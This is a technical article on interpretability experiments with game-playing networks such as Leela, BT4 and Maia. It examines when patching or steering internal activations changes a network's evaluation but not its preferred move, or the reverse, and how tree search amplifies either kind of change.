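Leela Zero's policy head instead combines the 256 numbers at each point into two, giving two maps of the board, and feeds them almost directly into the logit for playing at that point. Passing is also a legal move but has no point of its own, so the head computes the logit for passing mainly from the top edge of one map. The network shifts the rest of that map down a row to make room.

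The third row from the bottom of the other map also contributes to the pass logit. To test this, researchers built a position with several attractive moves on that row and rotated it to get four versions that are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network gave passing two to three times the probability in the version where those moves lay on the third row from the bottom. This confirms that the location of the activations matters to the policy head, at least for passing. The checkerboards come from the weights alone. All of this evidence concerns a convolutional network with no averaging in its value head.

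*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* lists several features from BT4's last layer that look like inputs for one head or the other. It describes each feature and checks the description against samples of positions. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting cases in which the feature is active.

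| Last-layer feature is active on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The starting square of the top predicted move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| The destination of the top predicted move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Every square, when the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Every square, when the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The pattern fits the heads well. A source–target policy head needs information about a move on that move's two squares. An averaging value head responds most, for a given total activation, when the signal is on every square. The starting-square feature is active in very few of the cases its description covers, so other features must provide most of the information about starting squares.

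However, these descriptions only report correlations. The paper's interventions measure effects on move probabilities and other features, not on V. A feature that is active across the whole board in winning positions may still give some destinations a larger bonus than others, which would make it a shared direction. Steering the two value features and recording both V and the move probabilities would test this.

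The same paper reports that the features behind a move become concentrated on its two squares in later layers. Over 1,000 random positions, those squares' share of the total effect rose with depth and was close to one by the last layer. The final value is not very informative, because the policy head computes a move's logit from only those squares. The earlier, gradual rise is more informative, because the network could still have moved the information from other squares until the last attention step.

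Ablating a single influential feature will usually change the policy, because few such features matter to both of the network's top two moves. The researchers took the 100 most influential features for each of these moves and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 7.05%, against 0.17% for randomly chosen features, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. A feature that matters to only one of the two moves cannot raise both logits equally, so its effect does not cancel in the softmax. Changes that raise all the logits together must come from other features or from combinations of many features.

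### Why the layer matters

Everything so far concerns pushes to the trunk's final output. The same formulas hold at an earlier layer if the gradients are taken with respect to that layer's activations, but later layers can change which heads a direction affects. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy network has a number g, and later layers add 0.5·g to h₁ and subtract 0.25·g from h₂. Lowering g by 1 then lowers V from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises P(A) from 60% to 71%. g affects both heads because it feeds into both h₁, which affects only the value head, and h₂, which affects only the policy head.

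A change to the board passes through every layer and can reach both heads, as an example from Monroe and Chalmers shows. In a game against Stockfish, Leela had the black pieces and trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4. Their largest network gave this move a probability of 37% and estimated the chances at 40.3% for a win, 54.1% for a draw and 5.6% for a loss. They then removed the white pawn on b2, so that the trap no longer worked. The pawn move fell to 4.8% and a rook move became the top choice. V fell from 0.35 to 0.12, although Black was now a pawn better off. Removing a pawn changes many concepts at once, so this example shows only that a single early change can have a different effect on each head's output.

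How far a push on one square spreads depends on the layers after it. In a transformer, one attention step can carry information between any two squares. In a convolutional network, information from h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out. Many of Leela's convolutional networks also average each channel over the board and use the result to rescale the activations, but this spreads a summary of the position, not the location of a piece. In a transformer, later layers can therefore copy a one-square push to the rest of the board, so the factor of 64 from the averaging value head applies only to a push made after the last attention step.

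The same article reports that in about half of the attention heads in BT4's layer 12, squares attend to b2, b4 and a3 for no obvious chess reason. It suggests that these three squares may store information about the whole board and pass it on to the others. If so, changing the activations at a3 in that layer could affect V far more than a3's share of the board would imply. This is a guess from attention patterns, and an intervention is needed to confirm it.

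The 128 units of the value head have no connection to the policy head, so intervening on them can change V but not the priors for that position. Intervening on the policy head's queries or keys likewise cannot change V. These one-sided effects result from the wiring, so they are not evidence of how the trunk represents a concept.

The wiring can also let an intervention change one value output without changing another. Monroe and Chalmers's networks have three value heads. One predicts the game's result, another predicts the search's estimate for the position, and the third predicts an average of the search's estimates over the next few moves. Each head computes its own 128 numbers from the trunk, so an intervention inside one leaves the other two unchanged. To affect play this way, an experimenter has to choose the head whose output the engine uses in search.

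## When does an intervention change the evaluation but not the preferred move?

The most direct evidence in chess comes from *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). When the researchers changed a chess transformer's internal representation of pins, the network's predicted value often changed, but its recommended move rarely did.

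### Pins in a network that scores one move at a time

The study used a 270-million-parameter network that plays without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. It takes a position and one legal move as input and returns probabilities for 128 equal ranges, or buckets, of win percentage, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected win percentage.

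This network has no separate policy head. Its evaluation and its ranking of moves come from the same numbers, so this case applies to AlphaZero-style networks only by analogy. In Leela, the preferred move may stay the same because the intervention never affected the policy head. Here, the reason must be how the moves' values compare with one another.

In an absolute pin, a piece stands between its own king and an enemy queen, rook or bishop, and may not leave that line because the king would then be in check. A linear probe on the network's activations identified pins much better than probes on the raw piece placement, on an untrained network or with random labels. The researchers then patched activations along a mean-difference direction, which is the average activation in positions that have a concept minus the average in positions that lack it.

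The patching changed the value predictions, but when the researchers scored the moves individually, the recommended move changed far less often than the predicted value bucket. They also tested a placebo direction for the broader concept of geometric alignment between a king and a sliding piece (a queen, rook or bishop). A push along the placebo direction had a larger effect than a push of the same size along the pin direction, although the two directions were nearly at right angles.

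Part of the gap between bucket changes and move changes comes from how little it takes to change a bucket. Ruoss and colleagues convert Stockfish's score, in hundredths of a pawn, into a win percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · score))

Near equality, one bucket covers less than a tenth of a pawn. The number of buckets is a design choice. An intervention that raises a prediction by half a percentage point should cross a boundary about 64% of the time with 128 buckets, but only 8% of the time with 16. Yet the smaller networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved 83.0% of puzzles with 16 buckets and 83.8% with 128. The rate of bucket changes can therefore depend heavily on a setting that barely affects how well the network plays.

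*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises caution with discrete measures and recommends including at least one measure that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. A change of move is discrete, so neither rate shows how far the push shifted the underlying values.

### All moves can gain or lose together

Suppose the network gives move A an expected win percentage of 58% and move B 55%, and no other move comes close.

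| Push | A | B | Change in A's bucket | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 55% | – | A |
| Both moves lose 6 points | 52% | 49% | 8 down | A |
| Only A loses 2 points | 56% | 55% | 3 down | A |
| Only A loses 4 points | 54% | 55% | 5 down | B |

All three pushes change A's bucket, but only the last changes the preferred move. The push that changes the evaluation most doesn't change the preferred move because it lowers the value of both moves by the same amount. Similarly, adding the same amount to every logit in a policy head doesn't change the softmax output, and a tree search also chooses by comparing moves with one another.

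Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this separation into a network that plays Atari video games. After a shared trunk, one stream of layers estimates the value of the current state, V, and another estimates the relative advantage of each action, A(a). The network adds them to get the action's value:

Q(a) = V + A(a)

Raising the state value V raises every action value Q equally, so the best action stays the same. In the driving game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded mainly when a car was directly ahead and the choice of steering mattered. A distant car can therefore affect the value estimate well before it affects the next action.

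The differences between actions' values can also be tiny compared with the value they share. In Seaquest, another Atari game, Wang and colleagues report that the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A 1% change in the state value is almost four times that gap, but it cannot change the choice if it shifts every action's value by the same amount.

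A shift common to all moves is a natural explanation when the concept is an extra rook, but less so when it is a pin. A player with a pinned knight has a reason to prefer moves that break the pin, and the opponent has a reason to attack the knight. If the network used pins in this way, changing the representation should favor some moves over others, and the preferred move should change at least where two moves are close.

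### The leading move can have too large a margin

An intervention that favors some moves over others may still be too small to change which one ranks first. In a policy head, the top move's lead is the difference between its logit and the runner-up's. If move A has a probability of 60% and move B has 30%, the lead is ln(0.6 / 0.3) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Lowering A's logit by 0.5 relative to all the other moves reduces A to 48% and raises B to 39%, so A is still the preferred move. Lowering it by 0.8 instead puts B ahead, by 45% to 40%. If the top move has 95% and its nearest rival has 3%, the lead is about 3.5, so displacing the top move would take a change about five times as large as in the first example.

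In reinforcement learning, the corresponding difference between action values is called the action gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports that it is central to the performance of agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compares the gap with the errors in those estimates. When the gap is much larger than the errors, the best action usually still has the highest estimate. When it is much smaller, the errors can easily change which action is chosen, but the replacement is almost as good. The errors do the most harm when they are about as large as the gap.

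How often an intervention changes the preferred move depends on the positions in the test set. The same intervention may change many moves in quiet openings, where several choices are about equal, and hardly any in positions with one obvious recapture. The higher rate in the openings doesn't necessarily mean that the concept matters more there or that the engine plays worse. Researchers can make the rate easier to interpret by reporting it separately for positions where the top two moves are close in value and positions where they are far apart.

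They can also measure the lead itself. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Represented but Not Used* with language models that navigate a grid or shop on a simulated website. They measured how much the difference in log-probability between two actions changed per unit of steering strength. This measure would register the push of 0.5 in the example above even though A stays in first place.

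### The scale can exaggerate or hide a change

AlphaZero's value head produces its evaluation, V, by passing its last number through the tanh function, which compresses any input into the range from −1 to +1. Raising the input from 0.5 to 1.0 raises V from 0.46 to 0.76, but raising it from 2.5 to 3.0 only raises V from 0.987 to 0.995. The average change in V over a set of positions therefore depends partly on how many of them were balanced before the intervention.

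Researchers can undo the compression with the inverse function:

atanh(V) = ½ · ln((1 + V) / (1 − V))

This gives a change of 0.5 in both cases.

Move probabilities compress in the same way, but not necessarily in the same positions. Take a balanced position with one obvious move, which has a probability of 95%. An intervention that adds 0.5 to the input of tanh raises V from 0 to 0.46. If it also lowers the move's log-odds by 0.5, the move's probability falls only to 92%. On the raw scales, the intervention seems to have a large effect on the evaluation and almost none on the policy. In a won position where two moves each have about 50%, changes of the same size would seem to have a large effect on the policy and almost none on the evaluation.

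The win percentages in Ruoss and colleagues' network also flatten out at large advantages. By their formula, an extra pawn adds about 9 percentage points (nearly 12 buckets) in an equal position, but less than one point for a player already ten pawns ahead. Any advantage above about 13 pawns falls into the top bucket, along with every forced mate.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a game between a 9-million-parameter version of the network and a human. The network had a mate in three and a mate in five, and it chose the slower one because both moves fell into the top bucket. When the moves' values are this close, even a tiny intervention could change the preferred move while the predicted bucket stayed the same. Saturation can therefore hide a change in the evaluation as well as make the policy look unaffected.

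### Does the concept inform the forecast?

If a push along the pin direction changes the evaluation substantially and the scale doesn't explain the change, the network may be using information about pins to forecast the result. Or the pin direction may overlap with something else that affects the forecast.

A mean-difference direction for pins could well capture more than pins, because positions with pins can differ from other positions in many ways. They may have more open lines, for instance, or the side with the pinned piece may usually be worse off. In the second case, the direction would include a component for a worse position. A push along it would then lower the values of all moves together, which would change many evaluation buckets but few recommended moves, even if the network made no use of the pins themselves.

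A control with random directions doesn't rule this out. The 270-million-parameter network represents each token with 1,024 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given direction. A pin direction with a cosine of 0.2 with the evaluation gradient would have about six times the effect of a random push because of that overlap alone.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used more demanding controls for steering in language models. It tested directions of the same length as the learned ones, but also directions computed from shuffled labels and directions that disrupted unrelated outputs by the same amount. All three had effects near zero, while the learned directions produced a mean gain of 0.124. These controls show that the learned direction matters, but they don't test whether the direction for a related concept would work just as well.

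To test this with a placebo, the researcher chooses a related concept that is likely to share the suspected confounds, finds its direction in the same way and applies a push of equal size. If the pin direction had a much larger effect than the placebo, that would support the view that the network's forecast depends on pins specifically. In the pin study, the placebo had the larger effect, so the change in value is not good evidence for that view.

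The network may use pins and king–slider alignment separately and give alignment more weight, so the placebo result doesn't prove that it ignores pins either. The near-right angle between the two directions is consistent with separate use, but also with a shared component along the evaluation gradient. If each direction has a cosine of 0.2 with that gradient and they have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is only 0.04.

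Matched positions would give a sharper test. Both groups would have an enemy rook, bishop or queen in line with the king and the same average evaluation, but only one group would contain pins. In the other, a second piece might also block the line, so that neither blocker is pinned. The difference between the groups' mean activations should then reflect much less of the alignment and the general evaluation. If shifting the network's activations in that direction still changed the value, there would be stronger evidence that pins themselves affect it.

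*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also proposes that a direction for Paris, for example, should make a language model more likely to produce words about Paris than words about Tokyo, and that a direction for Tokyo should do the reverse. Pins and alignment are not opposed in this way, because both may lower the same player's prospects. A more suitable prediction for chess is that a push along the pin direction will raise the values of moves that break a pin, relative to other moves, more than the placebo does.

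Work on another chess transformer, Maia-3, shows that a label can be too narrow even when causal evidence supports it. Earlier tests had suggested that one attention head detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The same researchers then used purpose-built probes in *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* and concluded that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

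A direction can also combine parts that affect behavior with parts that only help a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model probe for true and false statements into smaller features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

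### A different layer or direction may change the move

The recommended move may also stay the same because the researcher intervened at the wrong layer. In the pin study, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the most effect, in both the 270-million-parameter network and the 9-million-parameter version.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how an 80-layer language model represents its conversation partner's expertise, and found a wide separation of this kind. A probe read the expertise most accurately at layer 8, but patching the difference in expertise there produced only 1% of the full effect on a readout at the last layer. Patching at layer 36 produced 86%. A researcher who patched only at layer 8 would have concluded that the representation had almost no effect.

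Whether an intervention changes the chosen action also depends on its direction. In the grid task, Luo and colleagues found that in 34% to 58% of all states, a probe could identify the best action but the model chose a worse one. Steering along the probe's direction, by the amount the probe implied, had little effect on the choice, so in these models the direction that best reveals an action's value is a poor one for changing the action. They then learned another direction from how activations changed when the actions' values changed. Steering along it shifted the model's preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Random directions and directions learned from shuffled data did not do so reliably.

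## When does an intervention change the preferred move but not the evaluation?

When the old and new moves lead to equally good positions, the preferred move can change while V correctly stays the same. If the new move wins and the old one loses, V should usually rise, and if it doesn't, the intervention has made the two heads inconsistent. In most of the experiments that changed the moves a chess or Go network favors, the researchers recorded only the moves, so we can't tell which of these happened.

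### How much V should change

Suppose an intervention takes some probability, δ, away from move A and gives it to move B. Under the Bellman relation, where V is the policy-weighted average of the values after each move, the expected effect is

change in V = δ · (V after B − V after A)

V should therefore stay nearly constant if the two moves are about equally good or if a tiny shift in probability is enough to change the preferred move.

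The preferred move's lead in the policy head differs widely between two of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues published. In one, the policy head gives 40.4% to a rook move to f1, 23.0% to a rook move to h1 and 12.1% to the winning rook capture on g4. In the other, a pawn move leads the winning queen capture by 36.12% to 35.99%. The table shows the smallest shift that would bring the new move level with the old one, and how much V should then change.

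| Old move → new move | Probability shifted | Difference in V after the two moves | Expected change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to f1 → rook to h1 | 8.7 points | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| Rook to f1 → rook takes g4 | 14.1 points | 1.71 | +0.24 |
| Pawn to b5 → queen takes b1 | 0.07 points | 1.98 | +0.001 |

Switching between the two rook moves that give up no material is harmless. Switching from the pawn move to the queen capture turns a loss into a forced mate in two, but V should barely change because the policy already gave the capture almost as much probability as the pawn move. So when an intervention makes the network solve a new puzzle, whether V should change noticeably depends on the move probabilities before and after the intervention.

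This calculation tests whether the heads agree, not whether V is right. In the rook puzzle, V is −0.68 before any intervention, although the player has a winning move. If an intervention made the network choose that move and V stayed at −0.68, V would be inconsistent with the new policy as well as wrong about the position. A rise of 0.24 would remove the inconsistency, but V would still be far too low.

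### Steering Leela away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues used steering to change the preferred move in thousands of forgotten puzzles. They first applied the logit lens to 10,000 positions from engine games to see how the moves favored at each layer would change the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation. Early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

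To test whether this shift causes the network to drop winning moves, they built a steering direction for each concept and layer. Let Δc(m) be the change in concept c when the player makes move m, counted so that a positive number is good for that player. The policy's preference for the concept is the expected change:

C = Σ P(m) · Δc(m)

The researchers computed the gradient of C with respect to the layer's activations, averaged it over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares, and divided the result by its length. This gave one direction, v, of 768 numbers, which they added to every square:

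h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v

The strength α ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. At α = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a sizeable change.

As the logit of move m rises, C changes at the rate P(m) · (Δc(m) − C). Suppose there are three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they change the score for the opponent's threats by +20, 0 and −30 hundredths of a pawn. C is then +4, and the three rates are +8.0, −1.2 and −6.8. Steering along such a direction with a negative strength therefore mainly disfavors the first move, which is the safest, and favors the third, which is the riskiest.

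This calculation doesn't use V. The method finds directions that reorder the moves, which may or may not also change V.

### What the steering did to the moves

The researchers tested the steered policy, without search, on a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if the policy's top choices matched all the player's moves in the winning line or led to checkmate. The unmodified network solved 88.6%.

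Choosing the best strength and measuring its effect on the same puzzles would exaggerate the effect, so Sandmann and colleagues split the puzzles at random into two halves, chose the strength on one half and measured the solve rate on the other. They repeated this for 200 splits. Steering against concern for the opponent's threats at layer 13, the next-to-last layer, worked best and raised the solve rate to 92.4%. When they also chose the concept and the layer in the same way, the solve rate was 92.3%, and the choice was the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of the 200 splits.

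With the strength fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The newly solved puzzles included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the set and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved.

The researchers then applied the same setting to the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. After they removed 53 that also appeared in the general set, the steered network solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. This is a fair test of whether the setting carries over to new puzzles, but it can't show any harm, because the unmodified network fails all of them. The general set gives a better idea of the harm, since the steered network failed about 1.5% of the puzzles there that the unmodified network solved.

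Puzzles also suit this intervention because their solutions are often sacrifices or forcing moves. A policy that gives less weight to safety therefore has an advantage that it might not have in ordinary games. The results show that steering improves puzzle solving, but they don't show whether the steered network plays better chess.

### Is the effect specific to safety?

As a control, the researchers put 50 random directions through the same selection procedure. The safety-related directions did substantially better than the average random one. Directions for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the opponent's king vulnerability reached solve rates of 91.8% to 92.4% at their best layers. The direction for the player's own king safety worked only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

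The safety directions may simply favor captures and checks, whatever the risk, and the random directions don't rule this out. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a direction like that would help the network solve many of them.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 31 concepts. They measured how well each concept's change separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Concepts that separated them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.45 for recovered puzzles and 0.37 for the best solve rate. They then fitted this relationship on the 27 concepts not related to safety and used it to predict the four safety concepts. All four steered better than predicted, three of them by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical error and own king safety only slightly. The type of move therefore explains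 part of the effect but probably not all of it.

### Steering in an early layer

Steering also worked early in the network. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king at layer 2 raised the solve rate on all the puzzles to 92.1%, close to the 92.5% from the best setting at layer 13. But the network then failed 186 puzzles that it had solved without steering, compared with 129 at layer 13.

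For the 240 forgotten puzzles that this early push recovered, the researchers read the solution's probability at every later layer. From layer 2 until near the end of the network, it differed little from the probability without steering. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds arose in the final layer. Under steering, that layer lowered the solution's probability in only 32% of these puzzles, although the unsteered network's final output had dropped the solution in all of them.

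A push can affect the moves many layers after the one where a researcher adds it. The steered activations pass through twelve more layers, any of which could also turn the push into a change in V. Reading the policy at layer 5 or 8 would have shown little sign of the change in the moves, and reading V that early could likewise show little sign of a later change in V.

### V under steering

Sandmann and colleagues don't report V for the steered network. Their figures for the value head come from the unmodified network.

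We can't settle the question from the network's design either. Its value head flattens the board instead of averaging it, so the effects of steering all 64 squares may add up or cancel. Even activations steered at layer 13 go through one more layer before they reach the heads.

V may rise along with the policy's new preference for a winning move. Or the steering may affect the network's estimate of how dangerous the opponent's threats are, which could raise V even in positions with no better move. Measuring V in positions where the steering doesn't change the preferred move would help separate these explanations. The network computes V from the same steered activations as the policy, so the original puzzle runs could have supplied the first set of measurements with almost no extra computation.

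### A ladder in Go

Other experiments have produced large changes in the policy with much smaller interventions. In 2023, researchers studied how the Go program Leela Zero judges ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move. The group can escape if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path.

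The researchers built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a ladder breaker, with the attacker to move. The move that continues the ladder had a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. They then ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one.

Patching only channel 118 of 256 in the first five of the network's 40 blocks produced 79.9% of the full difference in log-probability, equivalent to a fall in probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Patching the next most influential channel produced only 15.7%. Information in this network can travel at most two points per block, so in one example it needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move, which means the judgment forms almost as early as it can.

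Channel 118 seems to carry information about a possible ladder breaker, which later layers combine with other information about the ladder. It is not a ladder detector, because when the researchers moved one stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same.

A breaker saves stones that the attacker would otherwise capture, so one would expect V to fall when the patch makes the network respond as if there were a breaker. The researchers measured only the log-probability of the ladder move, not V or how often the patch changed the preferred move. The experiment therefore shows that the patch affects the policy, but not whether it affects the two heads differently.

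### A missed checkmate

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* includes a change of preferred move. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8% and just ahead of a queen capture on d7 at 26.1%. Such failures are rare, as BT4's policy was right on 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

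The paper traces the mating move's reduced probability to White's own pawn on g2, which has no role in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raises the move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but ablating the feature that detects it on g2 has almost the same effect.

| Move | Probability before | Probability after ablation | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 90.6% | +1.49 |
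| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 1.2% | −3.05 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | −4.19 |

Much of the rise in the mating move's probability comes from the other moves' logits falling. If only the mating move's logit had changed, its probability would have risen to about 64%.

According to the paper, the pawn leads the network to overrate its defensive position. Ablating the pawn feature reduces another feature, linked to queen exchanges, by 37%. The researchers interpret this as the network treating its queen as less well protected and so more in need of moving. But when they steered the queen-exchange feature directly, at twice the strength of an ablation, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points. The pawn feature must therefore affect the policy mostly by other routes, or through several features together.

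The case also shows how much the expected change in V depends on the alternatives. Ablation moves 62 percentage points of probability to a move that wins immediately. V should rise a great deal if the other two captures throw away the win, but hardly change if they also win. V may even have been close to +1 before the ablation, because search finds a mate in one very easily and the value head learns from games played with search. The paper reports only move probabilities and feature activations for its interventions, so we can't tell which of these applies.

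### A head that seemed to detect forks

The knight-fork experiments on Maia-3 come closer to testing the preferred move systematically. Maia-3 imitates human players and chooses its moves without search. The experiments used its smallest version, which has 5 million parameters, in positions where a knight can attack the king and queen at once.

Removing the output of one attention head in layer 5 lowered the fork's logit by almost 3 units on average, while removing any other head in that layer lowered it by at most 0.14. The fork also stopped being the top-ranked move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head was removed.

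Tests on other moves weakened this evidence that the head detects forks. When a pawn forked the king and queen, removing the head changed the move's logit by only +0.10 on average. The researchers then compared four groups of knight moves, leaving out captures, promotions and checks.

| Knight move | Change in logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Good, makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good, quiet | −0.30 |
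| Bad, makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, quiet | +0.78 |

A positive number means that the head normally suppresses the move. Apart from the forks, the head most affects bad, quiet knight moves, so the researchers concluded that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

Part of this pattern could come from how the moves were chosen. A good move was one that the model already ranked first, and a bad move had a low rank and a probability of at most 2%. Almost any disturbance would therefore tend to make the good moves less likely and the bad moves more likely. This problem affects the comparison between quiet and threatening bad moves less, and the difference between those two groups is still large.

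Maia-3 also returns probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The researchers show these for the unmodified model in an example position, but they don't report how removing the head affects them. A fork that wins the queen is usually far better than the alternatives, so V should fall in many of the 62 positions where the fork lost first place. If it didn't, that would be good evidence for an effect on the policy alone. The change of label also matters here, because if the head assesses knight moves in general, the experiment doesn't test whether the concept of a fork affects V.

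### When V cannot change

In some experiments V cannot change because the intervention doesn't affect anything that feeds the value head. Sandmann and colleagues built a version of Leela whose policy head reads the next-to-last layer, while its value head still reads the complete trunk, so V stays the same in every position. The preferred move changes to the solution in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, and to a wrong move in 23.3% of the puzzles that the network normally solves.

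In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar separation by retraining Maia-2, an earlier network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They selected positions where the network blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

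The researchers froze the trunk and retrained only the final layer that turns its activations into move logits, training a separate version for each of 71 chess concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating setting. Any value computed from the frozen trunk would be the same before and after retraining.

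This shows that the activations at low ratings already contain enough information to choose much better moves. But the retraining supplied the correct moves as targets, so it doesn't show that the original policy head was using that information. On positions involving other concepts, the new layers did worse on average than the original layer in all but the lowest rating band.

Jiao and colleagues also steered features inside the trunk, which could affect V. Amplifying features related to the relevant concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. They report that the average loss of winning chances fell from 15.0 to 9.4 percentage points. This loss is calculated from an engine's evaluations of the chosen moves, so the drop shows that the moves improved but not whether V changed.

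### Unchanged or unmeasured?

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they measured | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety steering in Leela | Trunk activations | Puzzles solved | Not reported |
| Ladder patching in Leela Zero | Trunk activations | Log-probability of one move | Not reported |
| Pawn feature in BT4 | Trunk activations | Move probabilities | Not reported |
| Knight head in Maia-3 | Trunk activations | Logits and top move | Not reported |
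| Feature steering in Maia-2 | Trunk activations | Best moves and probe accuracy | Not reported |
| Next-to-last-layer policy in Leela | Input to the policy head | Top move | Unchanged by construction |
| Retrained policy layers in Maia-2 | Weights of the policy head | Best moves | Unchanged by construction |

V is therefore certain to stay the same only in the cases where researchers left the shared trunk alone. These cases prove that a network's preferred moves can change, and even improve greatly, while its evaluation stays fixed. They don't show how each head uses a concept. A difference between the heads could reveal something about that if the concept were changed in the trunk, but the five experiments that did change the trunk don't establish whether V rose, fell or stayed the same.

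Recording V would fill the gap, but a small average change wouldn't show that V was unchanged. V could rise by 0.2 in half the positions and fall by 0.2 in the rest, so the average absolute change matters too. A statistically non-significant difference is also weak evidence that V is unchanged, since the test may have used too few positions.

Jiao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they checked whether steering had damaged the concept information in Maia-2. They tested whether the average change in probe accuracy was within a margin of one percentage point. The change was 0.86 points, and the test supported equivalence (p = 0.031).

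The same approach would work for V if the margin were well below the change that the Bellman relation predicts. A margin of 0.05 would be informative for the rook capture on g4, where V should rise by at least 0.24. It would be useless for the queen capture on b1 if the steering only just changed the order of the moves, because V should then rise by about 0.001 even if the two heads agree perfectly.

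## What does tree search do to a change in the policy or in the value?

A change in the policy usually alters the played move only when the search budget is small, whereas a change in the values usually does so only when the budget is large. Both follow from how search divides its visits among the moves. Grill and colleagues derived a formula for this division in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, and it can be used to calculate when each change alters the played move.

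### The formula for visit shares

Each iteration follows the move with the highest score,

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where n is the number of visits to that move and N is the number of visits to all moves. Each visit lowers a move's bonus, so over many visits the scores draw level. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use this to give a short derivation. Call the common score k, ignore the 1 in the denominator, and write n as the move's share of the visits times N:

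Q(a) + (c / √N) · P(a) / share(a) = k

Grill and colleagues avoid dropping the 1 by giving every move one extra visit. With m legal moves, a move's share is then (1 + n) / (m + N). Solving for the share gives

share(a) = L · P(a) / (k − Q(a)), where L = c · √N / (m + N)

The constant k is greater than the highest Q and makes the shares add up to 1. A move gets a large share if its prior is high or if its Q is close to k.

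The same shares maximise the average Q minus the penalty for departing from the priors:

Σ share(a) · Q(a) − L · Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / share(a))

The second sum is the KL divergence between the priors and the shares, and L is the penalty's weight. With two moves and c = 1.25, L falls from 0.33 at 10 visits to 0.12 at 100 and 0.04 at 1,000. The penalty would be infinite if a move with a positive prior had a share of zero, so under the formula even a bad move gets some visits.

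### Two moves

Suppose the network gives move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2, and that Q is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. At 100 visits, L is 0.1225 and k is 0.311. A's share is 0.1225 × 0.8 / 0.111, or 88%, and B's is 0.1225 × 0.2 / 0.211, or 12%.

An intervention might swap the priors, the Qs or both. The table gives B's share in each case, with the Qs held fixed throughout the search. (In a real search they move, which matters later.)

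| Intervention | 10 visits | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Swap the priors | 74% | 60% | 28% | 10% |
| Swap the Qs | 26% | 40% | 72% | 90% |
| Swap both | 84% | 88% | 94% | 98% |

The engine plays the move with more than half of the visits. Swapping the priors makes it play B at 10 and 100 visits but not at 1,000. Swapping the Qs makes it play B only at 1,000 visits. Only swapping both changes the played move at every budget.

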